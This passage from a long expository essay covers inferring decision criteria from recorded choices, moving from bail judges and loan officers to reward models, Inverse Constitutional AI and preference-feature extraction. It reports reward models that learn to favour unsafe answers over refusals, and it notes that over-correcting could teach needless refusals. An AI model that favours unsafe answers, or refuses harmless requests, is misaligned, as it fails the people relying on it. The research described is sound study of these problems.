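However, guidelines can change a judge's incentives as well as her predictions. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to judges getting less of the blame when they follow a recommendation and the defendant offends. If so, the Philadelphia judges might have followed the guidelines to protect themselves, rather than because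 they had been wrong about the risks. An outcome model would not capture the aim of avoiding blame, and few judges would list it.

Asking for predictions and decisions separately would help. *Man and machine* describes laboratory studies that pay members of the public for accurate predictions from the same facts that an algorithm uses. A researcher could ask real judges to write down each defendant's chance of missing court before deciding on bail. If a judge's estimates were accurate but her decisions didn't follow them, she would probably have another aim. If her estimates were poor, she would be making a mistake about risk.

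### Rambachan's conditions

Without such estimates, a researcher has to work out from the decisions alone whether any reasonable combination of aims and private knowledge could explain them. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, sets out when this is possible. Two conditions are necessary:

- **Some cues matter only as predictors.** If every cue may affect a person's aims directly, almost any pattern of decisions can make sense. The loan officer might simply dislike lending to people who change jobs.
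- **The missing outcomes have limits.** If the people she refused could have had any default rate at all, she might have known that every one of them would default.

In the loan example, suppose the bank assigns applicants to officers at random. Of every 100 applicants whose only warning sign is frequent job changes, a more lenient colleague approves 95, and six of them default. Even if the other five would all have defaulted, the total would be at most 11 in 100. Our officer approves 60 in every 100 such applicants, and three of them default, so at most eight of the 40 she refuses, or 20 percent, would have defaulted.

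She also approves people who have only missed a payment, and 25 percent of them default, so she is approving riskier people than some she refuses. She can't justify this by private knowledge, because the 20 percent limit already allows for anything she might have known about the people she refused. Her decisions are defensible only if job changes or missed payments matter to her for some reason other than default.

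Rambachan applied this test to the New York bail data. As the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) explains, the test assumes that judges pursue their own aims using accurate predictions, which may draw on things only they can see. If no such judge could have made the recorded decisions, the real judge must be making systematic mistakes.

In the 2022 version of the paper, Rambachan separately tested each of the 25 judges with the most cases. The decisions of at least five judges (20 percent) failed the test even when race and age could affect a judge's aims in any way. At least eight judges failed when race and the seriousness of the charge could affect their aims instead. The remaining judges may also make mistakes, since the test detects only mistakes that no permitted aim or private knowledge could explain.

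Judges who failed the test treated the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. Rambachan found that letting an algorithm decide only these extreme cases would do at least as well as the judges. Letting it decide every case could do worse than the judges, depending on how one weighs jail against missed court dates. So a proven mistake about some defendants is a poor reason to disregard a judge's decisions about the others.

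Comparisons between judges and algorithms still depend on assumptions about missing outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when a judge sees more than the records contain, the data may give only a range of possible answers. To get a single answer, the researcher must assume that released and detained defendants with the same recorded facts would have behaved alike, an assumption the gang tattoos would violate.

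### Equal treatment

A decision-maker may also have a moral or legal reason to ignore an accurate predictor. If people from one district default more often, the outcome model will give weight to the district. A loan officer may give it none because she thinks it unfair to judge people by their neighbours. The model of her decisions then differs from the outcome model because of a principle, and better information about defaults would give her no reason to change her mind.

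Conversely, a model of decisions and a model of outcomes can give the same weight to a cue that the decision-maker shouldn't use. A judge who weighted race exactly in line with its statistical relationship to missed court dates would make no prediction mistake. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) point out that the usual outcome-based tests detect racial preferences and inaccurate stereotypes but miss discrimination based on accurate predictions.

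*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* tests whether judges release white and Black defendants at different rates when the defendants are equally likely to miss court or offend. It uses the near-random assignment of judges to estimate the average risk in each group, including people whom judges had detained. In New York City, about two-thirds of the gap in release rates remained after the adjustment for differences in risk.

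Rambachan's test can allow for a judge's attitude to race or age, but a judge who refuses on principle to use some other predictor may appear to underreact to risk. Such a refusal is more plausible for some predictors than for others. Whether the defendant has missed court before is one of the strongest predictors in the New York data, and it is hard to see why a judge whose legal task is to predict missed court dates should ignore it.

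## Extracting written principles from human preference data

AI developers also have large numbers of recorded decisions and few recorded reasons. To teach a language model what a good answer is, they show people, called annotators, two answers to the same request and record which one each person prefers. They then train a reward model, a neural network that gives every answer a score, to score the preferred answers higher. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score well. The usual formula for a reward model, as Zhang, Shi and colleagues explain in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), makes the chance of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

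$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the kidney models. A reward model is therefore a captured policy, although it usually describes the judgments of many people instead of one. Its scores come from millions or billions of weights, so nobody can find the criteria by reading them. Developers can check for features they already suspect, such as length or politeness, but not for features they haven't thought of.

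A bank can find out which borrowers defaulted, but most requests to a language model have no later outcome that shows which answer was better. A developer who wants to catch a bad criterion therefore has to find it in the choices people made between answers.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic published in 2022, developers write a list of principles, or constitution, and a language model uses it to decide which of two answers is better. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the choices and look for a list that would let a language model reproduce them:

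$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

In this formula, $c$ is the constitution, $p_o$ is the set of original choices, and $p_M(c)$ is the set of choices the language model $M$ makes when it follows $c$. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the model's choice matches the original. The limit of $n$ principles keeps the list short enough to read and stops it from simply describing every choice.

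The method has five steps:

1. A language model sees a pair of answers and the annotator's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A second model converts each principle into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. A program then groups principles with similar embeddings.
3. The program picks one principle at random from each group and drops the rest as near-duplicates.
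4. The language model applies each remaining principle to every pair. It votes for the answer that the principle favours, or marks the principle as irrelevant.
5. The program discards principles that are wrong more often than right, and those relevant to fewer than 10 percent of pairs. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top $n$.

Testing and filtering matter most. Performance dropped on every dataset the researchers tried when they left these steps out. This is unsurprising, because a principle proposed from one choice is only a guess. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) reports that many proposed principles were heavily tailored to the pair they came from. It suggests keeping the principle nearest the centre of each group instead of a random one.

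Findeis and colleagues first tried the method on choices constructed to follow known principles. One dataset had 30 pairs, ten for each of three arbitrary principles: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. In the second, the preferred answers were truthful, helpful and polite, and the third reversed those choices. The resulting constitutions often came close to the known principles. They clearly helped the language model reproduce the arbitrary and reversed choices, but made little difference on the second dataset, because the model already tended to choose truthful, helpful and polite answers.

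High agreement is therefore weak evidence for a constitution when the language model's preferences match the annotators', since the model could reproduce their choices with almost any list of principles, or none. A harder test is to reverse the annotators' choices, which the researchers did with 648 pairs from the AlpacaEval dataset, using half to find principles and half to check them. The model agreed with 34 percent of the reversed choices without a constitution and 61 percent with one. The principles must have caused the increase, because the model's own preferences favored the original choices.

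On the original, unreversed choices, the method found some principles that few people would endorse. One was to select the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity", which matched 57 percent of choices on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). On this public website, people put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Voters probably weren't looking for wordiness itself, but longer answers often contain more information, and length could be a proxy for that.

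The researchers also wrote constitutions for two individual users of the site, who had made only 9 and 12 choices. With so few choices, some principles could fit by luck, like the name Jared in the résumé-screening model, and the researchers had no choices left over to test the principles on.

### Starting from the difference between two answers

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first look for ways in which the two answers people chose between regularly differ, then test which of those differences predict the choices. They don't ask a language model to guess why someone made a choice.

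They first convert each answer into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. The result represents how the answers differ, but people can't read it, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to reconstruct its input from a few active features. Theirs has 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. With so few available, each feature tends to represent a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as one answer using more emojis. A feature's value is positive if the first answer has more of it and negative if the second does.

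Next, a language model looks at five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers. Another model uses only this description to label 300 other pairs. If its labels don't correlate significantly with the feature's values, the researchers discard the feature. On average, about 20 of the 32 features remain. The mug-shot study worked similarly, except that participants named the differences and raters checked the names.

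The last step is a regression for each feature:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The weight $\beta_j$ measures how feature $j$ is related to choices between answers of equal length. Without the length term, many features would get weight just because they tend to occur in longer answers.

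However, only length is held constant, so a feature's estimated effect may partly reflect other features that overlap with it. Movva and colleagues checked for this by running a joint regression on the ten strongest features in each of five datasets, and 47 of the 50 features were still significant. The sizes of their effects are less certain. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes on a French government-backed site similar to LMArena, modelled formatting, length and language together and found that many of their associations with votes overlapped.

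The researchers also chose the number of features, so the length of the list doesn't show how many criteria the annotators have. On one dataset, raising the number of features from 32 to 128 increased the number of distinct ones that the language model could describe reliably from 24 to 72.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

The first two steps use the answers but not people's choices between them. Movva and colleagues call the differences found this way "measurable preferences", and those that also predict which answer people chose "expressed preferences". If both answers in every pair reflect secular values, for example, the choices can't show whether annotators prefer secular or traditional ones. Similarly, the corn shows couldn't reveal whether graders disliked crooked rows, because the graders never saw any.

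Researchers would get quite different lists of what people care about from PRISM and Community Alignment, because the answers in the two datasets vary in different ways. Annotators for both datasets received the same instruction to start conversations about values. The answers in PRISM came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers at a time under instructions to make their values diverse. These answers were fairly consistent in style but differed in content, such as whether they discussed social justice or recommended practical steps.

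Criteria that every answer already meets will also be missing from the extracted principles. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) compared annotators' reasons for choosing answers with what other people said when asked which principles AI should follow. Words related to safety appeared in 2.5 percent of the reasons and 10.7 percent of the general statements. For fairness, the figures were 0.7 and 11.5 percent. The people and the questions were different, so the comparison is rough. But annotators will seldom mention safety if the models they are comparing seldom give unsafe answers, so a low weight for safety in such data is poor evidence that annotators don't care about it.

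### What the choices reward

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets: LMArena, PRISM, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF (Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers), votes on Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF and Tulu 3. They left out requests with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. For five of the datasets, the table compares how well the features and a reward model predicted choices. The last column gives the features' improvement over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) as a share of the reward model's improvement.

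| Dataset | AUC of features | AUC of reward model | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67 percent, which is impressive for a model that uses about four readable features per pair, but the share varies widely across datasets. On HH-RLHF, the features don't capture most of what the reward model learned. Some of it may depend on the request, which the features leave out. Even on LMArena, where the features explain most of what the reward model can predict, they don't explain most of the voting, because the reward model itself is far from perfect.

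The largest effect on LMArena was a penalty of 31 percentage points for refusing a request. At equal length, an answer wins about 35 percent of the time when it refuses and about 65 percent when its rival does, and the penalty is the difference between these rates. The researchers read examples and found that the refusals were often correct responses to toxic requests, while the winning answers contained unsafe material. Many voters were presumably judging replies to their own requests, which would explain why they preferred answers that gave them what they had asked for. HH-RLHF showed the opposite preference, with a 14-point penalty for going along with violent or illegal requests. Developers who mix the two datasets will train on contradictory criteria unless they notice and relabel some of the examples.

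A feature's name can also suggest the wrong criterion. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability had a 34-point penalty. The annotators were apparently penalizing irrelevance, because when the researchers read the examples, sustainability usually had nothing to do with the request. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since 75 percent of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalize sustainability even when someone asks about it.

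Movva and colleagues tested the features on 5,000 choices from Community Alignment that annotators had explained in writing. A language model compared each explanation with the four most active features for that pair of answers. At least one matched in 60.4 percent of cases, compared with 33.3 percent for four randomly chosen inactive features. This is good evidence that the method finds differences people notice, but weaker evidence that those differences decided the choice, because an active feature describes how the answers differ whether or not anyone cared. The explanations may also be mistaken, given the limits of self-report.

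The researchers say they cannot be sure that any feature causes people's choices, and that a reward model can learn a feature even if it doesn't. A proxy, meaning a feature that only correlates with the real cause, can mislead someone studying annotators. It remains a hazard for a developer who has recognized it as a proxy, because the language model will still be rewarded for producing it.

Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, taking the top ten features or principles from each on five datasets. Forty-three of their 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena. It tended to find broader principles, such as answering the question directly, and some of these added information that the features lacked.

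### Principles that conflict

Suppose a language model has a constitution with three principles: choose the more accurate answer, the shorter answer and the friendlier answer. One answer is accurate but long and cold, and the other is short and friendly but contains an error. The second answer wins two to one by majority vote, but the first wins if accuracy takes priority, and the constitution doesn't specify which rule to use.

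In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method of combining principles matters. They extracted principles from PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena with each of six language models, then kept the principles fixed and combined them in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority decided. The two methods picked the same answer only 73 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

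To improve the principles, the researchers then refined their method. The new version, ICAI+, tests each proposed principle on a small sample of choices and quickly drops those that rarely apply or are barely better than guessing. If a principle is only moderately accurate, a language model rewrites it using examples of choices the principle got right and wrong. The table shows how many choices each approach reproduced on new pairs, averaged over the 18 combinations of dataset and model.

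| How the principles are combined | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Most accurate relevant principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Refinement improved the language model's result by only one percentage point, within the margin of error of about two points. It helped majority voting more, and the two approaches then agreed on 78 percent of pairs. This matters because anyone can check a vote count, while a language model given a vague list can fill the gaps with its own preferences. That probably explains some of the language model's original advantage over voting.

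Decision trees did worst, perhaps because they are an inefficient way to count. A tree needs at least 32,768 endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among 31 principles exactly. Another option is to give each principle a weight. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) does this for choices between images, using logistic regression to select and weight the most useful principles. The result is a weighted sum much like Hoffman's, with written principles in place of test scores. The weights can settle conflicts between principles, but as in any weighted sum, they will be hard to interpret when the principles overlap.

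Language models can also interpret the same principle differently. Clifford and colleagues had all six models apply the same principles to the same pairs. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73 percent of the time. But a single model applying the same principle twice reached the same result only 80.5 percent of the time. Most of the disagreement between models therefore comes from each model's own inconsistency, and switching models adds seven or eight percentage points. Refining the principles hardly changed this. None of the six was among the strongest models of 2026, and stronger ones may be more consistent.

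Careful wording may help principles written by one model work for another. *Rationale Matters* (2026) trained a model to write criteria that other models could use to compare answers about images. With these criteria, one of those models improved its accuracy on a standard test from 66.1 to 69.9 percent. This shows that the criteria were useful to another model, but not that both models understood them the same way.

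### Whose criteria are they?

A principle extracted from pooled choices may not describe a particular annotator's preferences. In Community Alignment, answers written in paragraphs were much less popular than bulleted lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of annotators preferred paragraphs. The principle "use lists" would fit the pooled data but misdescribe what those annotators want.

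Some annotators may also have misunderstood what they were supposed to judge. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate rules to each of 123 people who had rated the safety of 350 conversations. The instructions were to rate only the model's reply. The fitted rules suggested that some people called a conversation unsafe when the user had said something harmful, even if the model replied safely. These people may have applied their criterion consistently, but to the wrong text. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of openly refusing. The instructions didn't cover this, so those ratings may reflect a real difference of opinion.

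In other cases there may be no stable criterion to find. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators sometimes answer without having a preference, or form one on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Removing highly inconsistent annotators from the data changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. Random errors would tend to cancel out, but the researchers found that the inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction. Some of the change may also come from losing annotators with different views.

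The language model that proposes principles can add criteria of its own. Bell and colleagues give the example of a user who wrote, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers politely asked what this meant, and the annotator preferred the longer one. The annotator wrote that the shorter answer seemed snarky because it asked the user to rephrase "in English". Like Nisbett and Wilson's outside observer, a language model that sees only the choice can offer only a plausible reason, such as that the longer answer was more detailed.

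Bell and colleagues therefore extract principles from annotators' written reasons, and add others from a survey of people's values. Of 51 people who compared the resulting constitution with one from Inverse Constitutional AI, 41 preferred it. Many participants liked the new constitution for its emphasis on safety, ethics and fairness, which are more common in the survey than in the reasons, so the result doesn't show that written reasons reveal criteria more accurately.

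Reading criteria from a reward model carries a similar risk. Zhang and colleagues build a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so that its score becomes a weighted sum of features that a language model can describe. The weights show what the reward model rewards, which is not necessarily what the annotators valued. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Llama-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom", while a Gemma-based one scored "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human choices. The original language models showed the same difference before any training on preferences. Annotators' comparisons of ordinary answers reveal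 little about whether they value freedom above love, so the reward model's scores on this question may come mostly from the language model it was built on.

The most direct way to separate these sources is to edit an answer and ask people to judge it again. Oesterling and colleagues tried this with language models as the annotators. They removed the features that a fitted rule had identified as unsafe, and in most cases the rule correctly predicted the annotator's new label. Sometimes the editing program only added a disclaimer, which is a weak test of the rule. They didn't repeat the experiment with people.

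To investigate the sustainability penalty, a researcher could show new annotators pairs of answers that differ only in whether they include a passage about the environment. Some requests should be about reducing pollution and others about something unrelated. If annotators reject answers with the passage only when it is off topic, the principle should mention relevance rather than the environment.

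## Using applied criteria to specify what we want

A developer who has reworded the sustainability principle in terms of relevance could check every other principle in the same way, then give a language model the finished list as a description of what people want. A bank could likewise program a computer to follow the captured policy of its best loan officer. The argument for using applied criteria like this has four premises:

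1. People's decisions follow good criteria that they can't fully state.
2. A model fitted to the decisions can recover these criteria.
3. People would endorse the criteria that the model recovers.
4. The criteria hold in new cases, including those the specification is for.

If all four are true, the recovered criteria can serve as a specification, a statement of what a person or program should aim for.

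People sometimes decide by good criteria that nobody has written down, but a criterion isn't good just because it is hard to state. Liu's loan officers apparently used something valuable that wasn't in the coded facts. The corn graders also had tacit criteria, but theirs had little to do with yield.

Models can often recover the criteria people apply, but seldom the exact weights. Even if a model recovered both perfectly, we still wouldn't know whether people endorse how they decide, or whether they would decide the same way in another setting.

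### What people do and what they want

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by three of the New York bail researchers and a fourth colleague, illustrates this problem with an imagined "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they have always kept only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that every bag gets eaten, so it orders larger bags, then more of them. It predicts very accurately what the owner will eat, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

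The researchers use "inversion problem" to mean any task that requires inferring a mental state, such as a preference or an expert opinion, from behaviour. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments record only how long echoes take to return, and turning those times into distances requires a theory of how sound travels through water, however many echoes are recorded. More data on snacking would likewise improve the pantry's predictions of snacking, but inferring what its owner wants would still require a theory of self-control.

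Programs that imitate experts have the same problem. A hospital that trains a program on radiologists' readings of X-rays wants it to learn their expertise, but the program learns from whatever they said on each occasion. Errors may be up to 25 percent more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Kleinberg and colleagues know of no such program that allows for fatigue, and say the data usually don't include how long the radiologist had been working. If tired radiologists made only random errors, a model fitted to many readings would average most of them out, as Goldberg's equations did for clinicians. But if tiredness made them miss a particular kind of fracture, the model would learn to miss it too.

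The researchers' best real-world example is an audit of Facebook that Agan and colleagues published in 2022. The news feed ranked posts by friends of another race (in the United States) or religion (in India) lower than posts by friends from the user's own group, even after the auditors accounted for how much the content interested the user. Yet when asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued both groups' posts about equally.

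Kleinberg and colleagues think the feed had learned a bias from users' quick, automatic clicks. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, didn't show the same pattern, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory version. This is fairly good evidence that the feed had learned a criterion its users don't endorse. But some users may have been embarrassed to admit that they preferred their own group, and we can't tell from the clicks how many were.

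A company can partly remedy this by comparing quick actions, such as clicking, with slower ones, such as reading to the end. It can also survey a small sample of users, learn how their behaviour relates to their considered answers, and apply the result to everyone else. Search engines already make a similar correction. People tend to click on whatever is at the top of the page, and eye-tracking studies measured this effect well enough for engineers to allow for it. In each case, someone has to decide which behaviour is better evidence of what people want. Kleinberg and colleagues favour the more deliberate choice, which is reasonable, but this is their own judgment and doesn't follow from the data.

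### One choice, opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function, $R$, which represents how much the person values each option, and a planner, $p$, which represents how the person turns those values into choices, including any biases. The resulting behaviour is written $p(R)$.

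Suppose a loan officer lends to Ana, who will probably repay, instead of Ben, who probably won't. All three of these explanations fit:

| What the officer values | How she chooses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment (Ana 1, Ben 0) | Takes the option she values most | Ana |
| Default (Ana −1, Ben 0) | Takes the option she values least | Ana |
| Nothing (Ana 0, Ben 0) | Follows a fixed rule that picks Ana | Ana |

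The explanation in which she wants defaults seems absurd, but it can match her decisions on every other file as well. To see why, define the reverse of a planner as the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Reversing both the planner and the rewards then changes nothing:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

We therefore can't tell the two explanations apart by observing more decisions. But a program that competently pursued the officer's supposed wish for defaults would lend to Ben.

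When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program, so the sensible explanation and its reverse are about equally simple.

Simplicity also favours explanations in which people never make mistakes. One of these is that the officer wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds. It takes little more than a list of her decisions to state. A realistic explanation also has to specify which of her decisions are mistakes and how bad they are. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to include many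 details like this. (Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their case without proving it. The result about opposite goals assumes only that the programming language can express a reversal briefly.)

A bank that uses the officer's captured policy as a specification in effect assumes that she wants to do exactly what she does. That assumption is simple and fits her decisions perfectly, but it treats every mistake she makes as one of her goals.

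The proof applies to someone who has only behaviour and a preference for simplicity to go on, but a bank knows more. It can assume that its officers would rather see loans repaid and that they usually prefer better options to worse ones, which rules out the possibility that they want defaults. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and note that people must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Rambachan's condition that some cues matter only as predictors is another example.

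Such assumptions easily exclude bizarre goals but help less with ordinary doubts. If the officer avoids applicants who change jobs often, she may be wrong about the risk or may have an aim that nobody has measured. The bank could ask her why, but one interview may not be enough to tell because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

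### Asking about features and asking about rules

A specification often serves a different purpose from the decisions it is based on. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this difference matters. They wrote four short codes: a dress code for offices and schools, a policy on school meals, rules about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal or obscene language in a comment.

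For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments and had 20 people assess every item under each of two conditions:

- **Descriptive.** People said whether each of the three features was present. They didn't see the rule, and the researchers counted a violation whenever a person reported at least one feature.
- **Normative.** People read the rule and said whether the item broke it. They then picked out the features that justified their answer.

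The descriptive condition produced more violations under all four codes, although the two conditions should logically give the same results, because an item breaks the rule if and only if it has one of the features. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. When each item was tested individually, the difference was statistically significant for 37.8 percent of the meals and 3.5 percent of the comments. With only 20 answers per item from each condition, this test could detect only large gaps, so smaller ones probably affected many more items.

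The researchers considered whether the setting explained the difference, because people who knew the rule also knew the setting, and an outfit might show too much skin for an office but not for a party. But a significant difference remained when they told people the setting without the rule. Whether people gave their verdict before or after listing the features also had no significant effect.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they know they are deciding whether someone broke a rule. Wrongly accusing a dog's owner might do harm, unlike wrongly describing the dog as large. This explanation is plausible, especially as the gap was usually widest for items that people disagreed about, but the study didn't test it directly.

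The difference carried over to models. Those trained on descriptive answers predicted people's verdicts on new items less accurately, and they more often predicted violations where people saw none. Training on descriptive answers lowered accuracy about as much as adding 20 to 40 percent noise to the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data. For the comments, training on verdicts instead of descriptions improved accuracy by 5.5 percent, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1 percent.

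The items and the prohibited features were the same in both conditions, and changing only the question made the models harsher. Criteria recovered from one kind of decision may therefore be wrong for another, even if they have the same names. The participants were online workers applying invented rules to strangers' photographs, so the gap could be larger or smaller when penalties are real.

People can make the same mistake with preference data. LMArena doesn't ask its voters whether a language model should give everyone the answers they vote for, and some who voted for an unsafe answer might say it shouldn't.

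### Recovered criteria as a draft

A more modest proposal is to treat recovered criteria as a draft for people to accept, amend or reject item by item. Their review is meant to show whether they endorse the criteria behind their decisions, so nobody has to assume that they do. The proposal only requires the model to sometimes find a criterion worth discussing that nobody would otherwise have listed.

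The US Air Force moved in this direction decades ago, as Joe Ward, one of the researchers involved, recalled in a 1995 message that appears in Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022). Ward and his colleagues wanted to assign recruits to jobs in a way that maximized the total value to the Air Force, but people kept objecting that nobody knew the value of a particular person in a particular job. The researchers replied that, in that case, the Air Force didn't need its career counsellors and could assign recruits at random. Since the counsellors were probably doing something useful, the researchers decided to fit equations to the counsellors' decisions and use the predictions as the missing values. This method, called policy capturing, relied on much the same argument as the four premises.

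Ward found that policy capturing made it hard for people to express interactions, in which the importance of one cue depends on another. In Ward's alternative, policy specifying, the decision-maker reviews a model's results, and the model is revised in response to their objections until the results seem right to them. *The Integrated Decision Modeling System (IDMS) User's Manual* (Fast, Taylor and Looper, 1991) explains how to do this with the Air Force's software. The decision-maker combines cues two at a time, giving a value to each extreme combination and saying how the value should rise or fall in between. The program then calculates the weights and displays a table of values for the decision-maker to check and correct.

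In late 1985, a small team used this method to design a new formula for assigning recruits during basic training. In *Processing and Classification of Enlistees (PACE) System Payoff Algorithm Development*, Pina, Emerson and colleagues (1988) give three reasons for the choice. An earlier Air Force system had used policy specifying successfully, the method needed only a few knowledgeable people instead of a lot of data, and there was no obvious measure of a good match between a person and a job.

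The team met weekly and settled on ten cues, including aptitude, interest in the job, the cost of training and how urgently the Air Force needed to fill the position. They wanted a recruit's aptitude to match the difficulty of the job, and they wanted the value of an assignment to fall twice as fast when aptitude was too low as when it was too high. A weighted sum can't express this, because it would give the same credit for extra aptitude in every job.

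To test the formula, the team invented a recruit with nearly ideal values on every cue, then made one thing worse at a time:

| What the team made worse | Value of the match |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.9 |
| Return on the cost of training | 78.4 |
| Wait before training starts | 74.5 |
| Recruit's interest in the job | 70.4 |
| Ability to complete the training | 69.0 |
| Match between aptitude and difficulty | 60.7 |
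| Urgency of filling the job | 54.2 |
| Everything | 13.1 |

A table like this is easier to review than a list of weights. It shows, for instance, that urgency could change the result by 26.7 points and the recruit's interest by only 10.5, a difference someone might dispute. The team found the order acceptable. But they were checking whether the formula reflected their policy, so their approval isn't evidence that recruits would do better in the jobs they got.

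Policy specifying doesn't use recorded decisions, so its success would show only that people can review a model, not that captured criteria make a good draft. Ward (1979), in *Creating Mathematical Models of Judgment Processes*, calls the combination of the two methods policy development, and Houston, in *The Use of Judgement Analysis and A Modified Canonical JAN*, describes how it works. The person sets the criteria she is sure about, and the researcher uses her decisions to fill in the rest. For example, if an equation for a loan officer has five cues and a constant, it has six unknown numbers. If the officer insists that age must count for nothing and that savings and income must count equally, only four remain, and the researcher fits those to her decisions.

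But reviewers need more than a list of their own weights. Researchers who study learning distinguish feedback about how the cues relate to the outcome from feedback about how the person uses the cues. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues report in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* that a 1989 review suggested the first kind was what improved people's predictions. This makes sense because a loan officer who learns that she gives great weight to job changes may just agree that she does. She has a reason to reconsider only when she also sees that job changes hardly affect the default rate. Weights alone may still be useful for disowned criteria, such as an interviewer's reaction to accents, which the person can reject without knowing anything about outcomes.

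### Changing a thousand votes

Movva and colleagues reviewed preference data in this way. They found that LMArena voters often preferred unsafe answers to refusals and rejected this criterion, so they took up to 1,000 pairs in which the answers differed most on it and reversed the votes to make the refusal the preferred answer. They then trained reward models on the original and altered data and compared them on RewardBench 2, a standard test of whether a reward model gives the best answer the highest score.

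On the safety questions, accuracy rose by 37 percentage points, from 8.9 percent with the original votes to 46.2 percent with 1,000 of them reversed. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the original model had evidently learned to favour unsafe answers, and the altered data removed that tendency. The new model was still wrong on more than half the questions. Its accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

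This shows that a readable criterion can be enough to find and correct a harmful pattern in a large dataset, though the experiment tested a small reward model, not a language model trained with it. The method is also limited because the feature measures refusal of any request, not just toxic ones. If the researchers went further down the list and reversed votes on harmless requests too, the reward model could learn to favour needless refusals.

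The same correction would also change LMArena's public ranking of language models, which is based on its users' votes. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with the reversed votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers decided which votes to reverse without asking the voters.

### Who should do the reviewing

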